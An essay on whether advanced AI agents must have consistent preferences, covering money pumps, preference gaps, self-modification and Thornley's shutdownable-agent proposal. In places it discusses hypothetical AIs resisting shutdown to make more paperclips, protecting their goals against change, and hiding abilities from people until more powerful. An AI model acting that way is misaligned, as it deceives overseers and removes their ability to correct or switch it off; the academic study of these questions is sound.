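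For today's AI systems, the designers' route is probably the most direct. As *Math for AI safety* points out, the dominant technique for training AI agents is reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. The reward can't contain a cycle, but the trained agent's preferences still might, because training penalises a cycle only if it reduces the agent's reward in situations that come up during training. The online essay *Agency and Coherence* suggests that competition adds less pressure towards consistency than one might expect. Consistent agents would actively seek out inconsistent ones to exploit, but developers have generally trained models alone, and a model trained alone falls only into the traps it happens to meet.

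All three routes start from an agent that already wants something. In the comments on Grace's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that an agent with weak or conflicting goals has a reason to pursue them more consistently. But he denied that intelligence alone is enough to give an agent goals. He could imagine, for example, a superintelligent expert system that answered questions but didn't care about anything. Grace replied that she had meant the argument to cover only the step from weak goals to strong ones. This is less of a problem for Omohundro, because his definition of an intelligent system already includes a goal. With a definition like Legg and Hutter's, one has to assume separately that the agent has a goal.

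### Would the agent see a reason to change?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace was the main author, lists conditions that something like self-reform would have to meet:

- The agent can detect that its preferences are inconsistent.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become consistent.
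- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

An agent can easily detect a cycle in its preferences among three cities, but 1,000 options make 499,500 pairs, and a cycle may involve any of them. The agent may also have no list of its preferences to check. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Grace that nobody has given a good account of what a preference is inside a real agent. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points are related to health, but trying to maximize them would not help a doctor design an artificial liver.

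Grace uses an example to show that inner conflict is real even if it is hard to define. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying their conversation. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Ngo could accept this and still say that we don't know what inside an AI corresponds to the couple.

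An agent might not meet the condition about motivation, even if its inconsistent preferences make it lose money. The taxi passenger wanted each ride more than the $50 it cost. Back in Berkeley and $150 poorer, the passenger could decide that the whole trip was a mistake. But as AI Impacts notes, an agent in this position could instead infer that losing the money was good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that were each good. The agent has no obvious reason to trust its preference for money over its preferences about cities. Grace admits that it isn't clear whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

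The puzzle gets worse if the inconsistency involves money. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar. But by its own valuations $1 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as $2, so it can conclude that it has lost nothing. The inconsistency also affects how it values other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to this agent, it is worth one apple and also two. An agent that can justify any valuation in this way can justify making its preferences less consistent as easily as more consistent.

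Yudkowsky would reply that the taxi passenger is not in such a bad state. Arbital assumes that the passenger has a coherent preference for money, or for something that money can buy, and that only the preferences about cities are circular. The passenger can then compare the end of the trip directly with the beginning. The city is the same and the passenger has less money, so the passenger can tell that the trip was a waste without consulting any of the circular preferences.

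Grace reasons similarly about an imaginary assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The program accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for what looks like a worse membership than the original. If the program prefers having money to wasting it, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

 

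Grace's puzzle has a good answer for an agent with one isolated cycle in its preferences, but not for an agent whose contradictions extend to everything it could use to measure a loss. Grace guesses that, in practice, inconsistent creatures often want to make their preferences consistent.

Even an agent that wants consistent preferences has to decide which preference to give up. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. Suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to swap C for A, and the original AI, which prefers C, would see this as spending money to make things worse. A successor that was indifferent between all three wouldn't pay for any swap, but it would also pass up swaps that the original considers improvements.

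Omohundro's own account suggests why an intelligent agent might leave its preferences inconsistent. He expects systems to protect their goals, so a chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. An agent with inconsistent preferences might protect each of them for the same reason. In *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines Omohundro's thesis, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh add that an expected utility maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might therefore decide that writing them down as a utility function is too dangerous.

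Grace expects the changes to be smaller than this. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After making its preferences consistent, it will probably value a red ball at about twelve blue ones, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as a wish to ride a dolphin. That would reassure an agent with small inconsistencies, but an agent with a cycle among the things it cares about most would still have to give up something important.

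### Could it rewrite itself safely?

Some agents have a much clearer reason to rewrite themselves. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that divides the value of any payment by one plus the number of days it has to wait. On Tuesday it will have to choose between $16 that day and $30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait for the $30. But on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the $16.

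Like Ulysses, this agent has no cycle in its preferences but disagrees with its later self. On Monday it knows exactly what change it wants, and it can rewrite itself to keep using Monday's weights, so that on Tuesday it still compares 8 with 10 and waits.

Even this agent might leave its preferences alone. Miller and Yampolskiy give six possible reasons:

- Its creators may have prevented it from making the change.
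- It may not want to make the change.
- It may be able to bind its future self in some other way.
- It may want to hide its abilities from people until it is more powerful.
- It may have more urgent uses for the time.
- Relativity may leave it without a fixed measure of elapsed time on which to base its new preferences.

The third of these could even involve the agent making its future self less intelligent, so that the future self would defer to the plans its more intelligent past self had made. The agent would then behave more consistently because it had given up intelligence.

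Self-modification is also risky. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) proves that an agent will not change its utility function if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its current one. An agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident and perform badly. The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents that choose slightly worse actions.

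In their model, an agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. If its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, then after t steps of possible self-modification it may be losing as much as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the most that any agent could earn. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.21 at step 30, and the maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, a modification that will ruin its performance at step 67 looks like a tiny mistake, of the size the agent is prone to make.

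Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals don't deteriorate in this way. Tětek and colleagues also describe worst cases, and assume the agent can change anything about itself at any time with nobody to correct it. Omohundro expects systems to study themselves carefully before making changes, which should help. But an imperfect agent has to do this with its own imperfect reasoning, so we can't assume that each round of self-improvement leaves it with fewer flaws.

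### Is consistency worth the price?

Bales doubts that AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, and so considers a broader argument. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, keep the best systems and discard the rest, and use AI to help. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should remove the problem. Bales agrees that it will make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but argues that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits.

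One reason an intelligent agent might leave its preferences inconsistent is that it gains nothing from preventing exploitation that would never happen. To exploit a cycle in an AI's preferences about a rare mineral, someone would have to know about the cycle, want to take advantage of it and have access to the mineral. Suppose exploitation would cost the AI $150 but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The expected loss is 15 cents, so a one-dollar repair would cost more than it saves.

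Consistent preferences also give little protection against the usual ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters rely on false information, and investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than the people they trade with. A developer worried about such losses might do better to teach the AI about finance than to check its preferences for cycles.

Judging by company boards, successful agents can live with inconsistent preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each person's preferences are consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because voting has other advantages.

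Omohundro could reply that he would expect this, since markets remove only the flaws that rivals are exploiting. But board members can also examine their own procedures, read about voting cycles and change the rules, and they mostly don't. Bales regards the comparison as only suggestive. That seems right, because to avoid cycles a board would have to take power away from some of its members, and a single AI might not face that obstacle.

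An agent may also be able to avoid losses without overhauling its preferences. One reader of Grace's essay suggested that it could adopt a quick fix against a particular money pump, which would give it less reason to change anything else. The taxi passenger, for instance, could refuse to pay for a third ride in one day. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a similar point about people in *AI prediction case study 5*. We buy extended warranties we don't need, but we rarely lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An agent that isn't yet an expected utility maximiser has no particular reason to find such small losses intolerable, as a maximiser would.

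Removing every money pump also would not necessarily turn an agent into an expected utility maximiser, because expected utility theory requires continuity, and no true money-pump argument supports continuity. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of this, however small, which violates continuity. But it would get something it wanted for its money, and a swindler who promised to prevent infinite suffering for £100 would still have to persuade it that this was the best use of the money.

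Bales does accept the weaker conclusion that the risk of exploitation will probably push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where someone is likely to exploit it. Since any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function, we learn little from this until we know roughly what the AI values. AI Impacts also thinks there is some pressure towards consistency, but says that for all we know it may be too weak to matter in many cases.

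Evidence from human behavior doesn't settle the question. Omohundro cites the money people spend on self-improvement as evidence for his view. Armstrong and his co-authors reply that many people have no wish to become more rational, and quote the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to act for Satan. Grace observes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so the pressure on us to become consistent can't have been very strong. But she adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took our ancestors just as long, and that the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is for an agent to change. A program might be able to edit the part of itself that makes it prefer a guaranteed $2,400, which a person can't do.

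## Can an agent avoid exploitation without fully consistent preferences?

An agent with cyclic preferences can sometimes keep its money by planning ahead. The basic money pump took $3 from the agent because it considered each swap as though no other would follow. Suppose instead that it knows about all three offers in advance, and that refusing any of them ends the trading. It can then work backwards from the last offer:

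- At the third offer it would hold B and have paid $2. It prefers A to B, so it would pay another dollar and end with A, $3 poorer.
- At the second offer it would hold C and have paid $1. Accepting leads to A and a total loss of $3, while refusing leaves it with C and a loss of $1. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore means ending with C minus $1, and refusing means keeping A. It prefers C to A by more than a dollar, so it accepts.

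The agent trades once and stops. It has made an ordinary purchase, paying a dollar for something it preferred to A, and its preferences are still cyclic.

Whether an agent loses money depends on how it plans as well as on what it prefers. An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money if it never looks ahead. Gustafsson describes an infinite series of offers, each giving the agent more money than the last. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. An agent that prefers more money to less and judges each offer separately never stops, so it loses everything and pays the penalty. Nobody could run such a scheme, and in a finite series, an agent with consistent preferences that makes only swaps it likes must end up with something it prefers to what it started with.

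### Pumps that work against foresight

Foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences from every trader. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) accept that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you're irrational. They describe two money pumps that exploit the agent even with this knowledge.

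Rabinowicz published the older one in 2000. It uses a persistent trader, who repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. The swaps are the same as before, except that only the last one, from B back to A, carries a fee. Suppose the agent has already swapped A for C and the trader offers B. If the agent refuses, it will get the same offer again and accept it, ending with B. If it accepts now, it will go on to buy back A, which it prefers to B even with the fee. So it accepts. If it had refused the first offer, similar reasoning would have led it to B. At the start, then, it is choosing between A minus the fee and B, so it makes all three swaps.

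This calculation relies on what the agent would do after refusing the first offer, but according to the argument, refusing is irrational. An agent that has just acted irrationally may not trust itself to choose well later, and without that trust it can't predict where refusing would lead.

The newer pump avoids the problem by asking for the money first. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

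| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 for no more offers | Keeps A, $1 poorer | Gets offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | Has B | Gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | Has C | Keeps A for free |

At offer 3 the agent would take C. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between B and C, so it would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A minus $1 and B, and the agent pays the dollar. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

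The agent pays here because it has foresight. A short-sighted agent with the same preferences would refuse to give away a dollar, refuse B because it prefers A, and then accept C. It would end up with something it prefers to A and pay nothing.

The loss can also be much larger than a dollar. If the agent will always pay one more cent to move to the next option in its cycle, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend the series of offers until the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer to avoid about a hundred million later offers.

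The agent could follow another cautious rule and refuse any path that might end in a result it would never have picked from the full list. Nobody would pick "A minus $1" from a list that included A, so under this rule the agent refuses offer 1. Gustafsson has a pump for this agent too. The agent holds a ticket with an equal chance of winning A, B or C, and the trader offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the trader will wait for the draw and then offer, for $2, to swap the prize for the one the agent prefers to it. The agent knows it will accept whichever prize it wins. Refusing therefore leaves it with an equal chance of the three prizes and $2 less, while paying now leaves it with the same chances and only $1 less. It would never have picked either result from the full list, so its rule doesn't help it choose, and it pays the dollar.

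### Making a plan and sticking to it

Like the basic pump, all of these work only if the agent's preferences stay the same and it will pay to satisfy them. The pump with the upfront payment also requires the agent to stay rational, and to expect that it will, at every point it could reach by choosing rationally. These assumptions are fairly modest. A more controversial one is that only the options still available should affect a choice, so offers the agent has already refused should make no difference.

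Sticking to a plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice, violates that last assumption. Faced with the upfront payment, a resolute agent could plan to refuse everything, follow through, and keep A for free. But at offer 3 it would have to turn down C, which it prefers to A.

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for the agent to choose against its own preference in this way, because by offer 3 the plan no longer leads to anything it prefers to C. The agent might instead change its preferences when it makes the plan, so that C no longer tempts it. He argues that it then escapes only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which suggests there was something wrong with them. The agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of being money-pumped, but Gustafsson regards this as worrying about a sunk cost.

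These are good objections if we want to know whether cyclic preferences are rational. They matter less for predicting whether an agent with them will lose money, because the agent can refuse C even if refusing is irrational.

### What the theorems say about losing money

In 2023 Thornley reviewed the "coherence theorems" that people cite to show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and found that none of them states this. Writers on AI have often claimed that they do.

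The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the similar Bolker–Jeffrey theorem don't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions behave like probabilities, is also only about beliefs.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent needs consistent preferences to avoid exploitation. According to the theorem, roughly, a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it has no implications for an agent that violates either axiom.

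Thornley traces the mistaken claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which set out to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities, and finds two errors in it. Omohundro ignores continuity, and he also ignores completeness, which leads him to treat having no cycles as equivalent to being transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C has no cycle, yet it violates transitivity. Omohundro's argument for independence is also too brief to establish much. He describes it as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by Green, but Green assumed all the other axioms and claimed to offer only qualified support for independence.

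### The egg and the album

So completeness needs its own argument. Thornley's example of a preferential gap is someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album. Like the graduate choosing between law and music, they prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make them prefer it.

Philosophers call this a small-improvement argument when they use such cases to show that preferences can be incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that such arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete. The egg example fits this conclusion. If the owner had to be exactly indifferent in both comparisons, the egg with a dollar would be as good as the album, and the album as good as the egg alone. This contradicts the owner's preference for having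 the dollar. The contradiction disappears if the owner can neither prefer one item to the other nor be indifferent between them.

A trader can exploit the gap if the owner accepts two swaps. The owner prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but has a gap between the album and each of them. The trader first offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album plus $1. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but an owner who makes both has paid a dollar for an egg they already had.

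The owner's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. The owner can keep the egg, or take the album and stop trading. Gustafsson agrees that this would be a poor scheme for a trader, who may end up just swapping an album for an egg.

Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the chance of a loss. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The owner turned down the egg when they took the album. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the owner keeps the album. This doesn't go against the owner's preferences, because they have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

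Thornley argues that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it has foresight. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y if Y is worse than X. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if Z was even worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned down X if that left it with only worse options.

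An agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the policy without ever choosing an option it likes less than another on offer, but only if its preferences are transitive. The policy would also save a cyclic agent from the upfront payment. Having refused to pay the $1, the cyclic agent couldn't take B, which it ranks below A minus $1, and having refused B, it couldn't take C. But at the last offer it would have to keep A while preferring C.

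### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson has a cleverer pump for agents with gaps. In terms of the egg and the album, it goes like this, with acceptance again ending the trading:

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 for no more offers | Egg minus $1 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $2 for no more offers | Egg minus $2 | Gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | Album | Gets offer 4 |
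| 4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1 | Album minus $1 | Egg |

Gustafsson assumes that a rational owner avoids any path that might turn out worse than stopping and can't turn out better. At offer 4, the owner might choose either option. Going on to offer 4 could therefore leave the owner with the album minus $1, and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the album, so the owner takes the album at offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the owner might choose either. Going on to offer 2 could therefore leave the owner with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg minus $1, so the owner pays the dollar at offer 1.

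The argument works only if the owner worries about making a bad choice later, and an owner who follows Thornley's policy doesn't. If they have refused to pay $1, they won't pay $2, and if they have refused the album, they won't accept it with a dollar missing. They end up with the egg or the album and lose nothing.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that you should follow your plan unless you prefer not to. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required following it, but he doesn't think rationality does. By offer 4, the full-value album is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting the cheaper one.

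He may be right, but an agent can follow the rule even if it isn't obliged to. It then keeps its money without acting against any of its preferences. Thornley (2025) applies this point to artificial agents in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, arguing that we may be able to train them to stick to plans and that, if they do, money pumps give them no reason to complete their preferences.

Bales doubted that the benefits of full consistency would outweigh its drawbacks for an AI. Thornley's policy gives an agent with gaps in its preferences a less demanding way to avoid exploitation.

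### Is an agent with gaps really an agent?

Thornley's argument started a long online discussion. One critic thought the dispute was mostly about words, since theorems always have assumptions and a plain English summary needn't list them all. The critic also offered a small theorem that an agent's preferences are transitive if it can put a price on every switch between possible worlds and no series of switches that ends where it began makes it pay overall. Thornley accepted the theorem, but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. Pricing every switch also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. By the end, the two agreed on what the theorems prove but disagreed about whether anyone had been seriously misled.

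Another critic argued that a trader could fill in an agent's missing preferences for it. If the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent won't object. Thornley's policy answers this criticism because the agent will object to any swap that leaves it with something worse than it has already turned down.

The same critic then compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a rock. The critic argued that no theorem about preferences can show that a rock is making a mistake, because a rock doesn't want anything, and that an agent with gaps might be partway between a rock and a full agent. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad example because we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He asked the critic to imagine instead an agent as powerful as they liked,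 with a gap between two of its options.

The critic asked what such an agent would do, and another reader suggested an example. Suppose an agent prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another if the first has more of one fruit and at least as many of the other. It prefers four apples and a banana to three apples and a banana, but it has a gap between three apples with one banana and one apple with three bananas. With Thornley's policy, it can keep collecting fruit without trading down to a worse basket. It seems to be an agent in any ordinary sense, though an agent with gaps between almost all its options would have little to aim for.

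Another reply was that completeness is still the natural thing to expect, because avoiding exploitation without it requires knowledge of future trades, foresight and a special policy, and because an agent with one gap in its preferences barely differs from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed that the extra assumptions are needed, and that people trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well end up with something close to a maximiser. But an agent can have any number of gaps, and one with many may behave quite differently from a maximiser. Thornley also denied that the threat of money pumps would later turn a powerful agent with gaps into a maximiser.

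Planning might also remove preference gaps in practice. An owner who has swapped the egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as if they preferred the album. After enough such choices, the owner might behave exactly like someone with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses this worry with a rule close to Thornley's. The agent may choose any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan that is acceptable now. An agent with foresight that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when uncertain about the future. Its preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they don't contain cycles.

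The article likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have started towards the water, so this doesn't show that it prefers hay. If the agent knows what it may face, its choices only carry out a plan that it picked freely. For agents that meet options they had never considered, the article proves that the number of options they can't compare limits how far the gaps in their preferences can close, and that some gaps always remain. These results show that such gaps needn't lead agents into dominated strategies, contrary to what John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued.

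### Gaps on purpose

Some researchers want to build agents with gaps in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews a theorem by Thornley about when an AI will let people switch it off. Under the theorem's assumptions, which include transitive preferences and foresight, an agent chooses by its preferences over the results. Many agents would therefore prevent a shutdown, because they would expect to do more good by staying on. Thornley points out that the theorem also assumes complete preferences, so he proposes training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, while still having preferences between lives of the same length.

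His example is an AI that cares only about paperclips. If it allows a shutdown, it has a 90% chance of making one paperclip before it is switched off and a 10% chance of lasting longer and making three. Resisting costs it a paperclip but makes a long life more likely, so it has a 10% chance of making none and a 90% chance of making two. The expected totals are:

Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

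An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares short lives only with short lives, and long lives only with long ones. If its life is short, it makes one paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting. If its life is long, it makes three by allowing shutdown and two by resisting. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it.

This assumes that the agent won't give anything up to change the odds of getting one option rather than another when it has no preference between them. Thornley thinks any competent agent will satisfy this condition, just as a customer with no favourite ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to choose randomly between short and long lives. They rewarded the agents less for repeatedly choosing the same length, and hid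 the agents' earlier choices from them.

### What a money pump test measures

The paperclip agent shows how gaps in preferences can lower a score. A tester who counted paperclips would score it 1.2 on average, when it could have scored 1.8, and might call it less intelligent even though it did nothing wrong by its own preferences. Whether the lower score is fair again depends on whose goals define success.

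Money pumps are an even less direct test of consistency. An agent that keeps its money may have consistent preferences, but it may instead have cyclic preferences and enough foresight to stop trading in time, or gaps in its preferences and a policy like Thornley's. Losing money is also ambiguous evidence, because an agent with gaps may lose it only because it didn't know which trades would come next or can't remember which options it has turned down.

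A tester could separate foresight from consistent preferences by running the same series of swaps twice, once with all the offers announced in advance and once without warning. An agent that loses money only in the second version was relying on foresight in the first. The tester could also ask about each pair of options separately, with no trades to follow, so that planning can't hide a cycle in the agent's preferences.

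But according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing a choice between two things that an agent can't compare can make a fully rational agent look less than fully rational. The owner of the egg might choose the album over the egg with a dollar on Monday, and the egg alone over the album on Tuesday. Since the owner prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, a tester who treated each choice as a preference would record a cycle. Repeating each question many times would help, because the owner would sometimes choose the egg and sometimes the album, with or without the dollar.

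## Does consistency rule out any behaviour?

A tester who records a cycle in someone's choices assumes that the options were the same each time they came up. An agent that pays $3 to swap its way from A back to A looks foolish because we describe both the start and the end as "having A". But if the agent enjoys swapping, "A after three swaps" is a different outcome from plain "A", and it may be worth $3. In 2018 Rohin Shah extended this reasoning to argue that consistency alone rules out no behaviour.

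If Shah is right, every agent counts as consistent, so consistency is no evidence that one agent is more intelligent than another. The claim that intelligent agents become consistent would also be uninformative, because unintelligent agents would be consistent too.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any agent and write down its policy, which fixes what it does after every possible history. Then define a utility function:

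U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of these numbers over its life. It gets 1 at every step, and would have got 0 at any step where it acted differently. So the agent maximises U, whatever its policy is.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. If it twitches left, right, right, left, it scores 4, whereas twitching left at the third step would have scored at most 3. The victim of the money pump also maximises U, since it scores 3 for its three swaps and would have scored only 2 if it had refused the last. Even a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator maximises U if U assigns 1 to every movement the robot might make.

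None of this means the robot is trying to twitch. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to prevent its own breakdown, and perhaps to collect spare parts. Shah's robot just twitches until it breaks. He concludes that an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense of acting as though it is trying to achieve something.

A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out a gap in the argument. Suppose the robot twitches its way along a table and falls off the edge at step 10, having earned 10. If it had turned back at step 10, it would have earned nothing for that step, but it could then have followed its policy for another 90 steps and finished with 9 + 0 + 90 = 99, so falling off doesn't maximise U. The fix is to give the agent 0 at every later step once it has departed from its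 policy, so that turning back earns only 9. Shah replied that he had been imagining an agent that goes on forever, for which either version works. The correction extends the argument to cases where an action can lengthen or shorten the agent's life.

Shah grants that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem tells someone who already has probabilities and a ranking of outcomes how to choose between gambles. But in a world without chance, an observer who knows an agent's whole policy sees only one history happen. The observer can rank that history first and tie all the others below it, and this ranking has no cycles. AI Impacts accepts this part of the argument.

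Shah thinks the twitching robot could in principle be intelligent. It might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many results, while nothing in the model affected its motors. It would score badly on Legg and Hutter's scale, since it would collect rewards only where twitching happened to earn them. On either view, observers could not judge how clever the robot was from the fact that its behaviour fitted a utility function.

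### Whole histories or single moments?

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly sided with Shah. He first pointed out that the four axioms apply to hypothetical choices between every pair of lotteries, all at one moment, while Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimised agents appear coherent is about what an observer sees an agent do over time. To apply the axioms to that behaviour, we have to say what counts as an outcome. Ngo considered that an outcome could be either a state of the whole universe at one instant or a history of it from beginning to end.

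His test case is a traveller like Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back. If outcomes are states, the traveller is inconsistent. To see why, let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be the value, in dollars, of being in each city, including the value of whatever the traveller can go on to do from there. The traveller could have stayed put each time, so each payment implies an inequality:

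V(J) − 50 > V(F)

V(B) − 50 > V(J)

V(F) − 50 > V(B)

Adding the three inequalities cancels the V's and leaves −150 > 0, which is impossible, so no fixed values for the three cities can explain the trip.

If outcomes are histories, the trip is consistent. The traveller prefers a history that includes a tour of the Bay Area to one that doesn't, and is willing to pay $150 for it. Every other sequence of choices can be made consistent in the same way, as in Shah's construction. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have meant outcomes to be histories.

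Preferences over histories can still contradict one another. An agent might prefer history A to B, B to C, and C to A. But only one history ever happens, so the agent never gets to act on all three preferences, and watching it won't reveal the contradiction. An interviewer could find it by asking. (A determined defender of Shah's construction could treat the agent's three answers as three more actions, and award it 1 for each.)

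Ngo's main objection to defining outcomes as states of the world is that this excludes goals that seem reasonable. For example, you might want to write a book that at least one person will read in each year of the next millennium. The state of the world at any one moment couldn't settle whether you had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might have been lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who care about acting virtuously or following moral rules care about how things come about as well as how they end up, and that almost everyone is like this to some extent.

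One could object that physics is reversible, so a complete snapshot of the universe contains information about its whole past, including every reader of the book. Ngo answers that if we count that information, a preference over states can depend on anything that ever happened. Preferences over states then have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

States also never recur exactly. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, the last $50 bought a move to a new state, so the final inequality should have had a different V in it, and the contradiction disappears. Since something always changes, no series of real choices could prove that an agent's preferences over exact states are inconsistent.

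In everyday life we ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we think they have contradicted themselves, even though they now remember the first offer. We are often right to ignore a memory, but sometimes gaining it is the reason for acting. Someone who travels across town to look at a flat, dislikes it and comes home has only spent money if we ignore what they learned, yet learning it was worth the fare. The axioms don't specify which memories to count.

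In a revised version, Ngo added that an agent's beliefs can also excuse its behaviour. Suppose the traveller thinks that anyone who completes the circuit has a good chance of winning a car. The trip then makes sense even if the traveller cares only about money and cars. An observer can't infer beliefs from behaviour, so some strange belief will always justify what the agent did. We could insist on reasonable beliefs, but people don't agree on what those are.

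Ngo concluded that formal coherence does not help predict what real agents will do, and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later lost confidence that his two definitions were useful, but he stood by the overall argument.

### What consistency rules out once the outcomes are fixed

The argument so far depends on being free to redescribe the outcomes. Take that freedom away and consistency becomes very demanding.

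Suppose everyone agrees that three options, A, B and C, stay the same throughout. A tester offers an agent each pair, and the agent picks one option from it. With three pairs and two possible answers for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of choice. Six match the six possible rankings of the options. The other two are cycles, one in each direction.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The number of possible patterns of choices across these pairs is 2 raised to that power, which grows much faster than the number of rankings, n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

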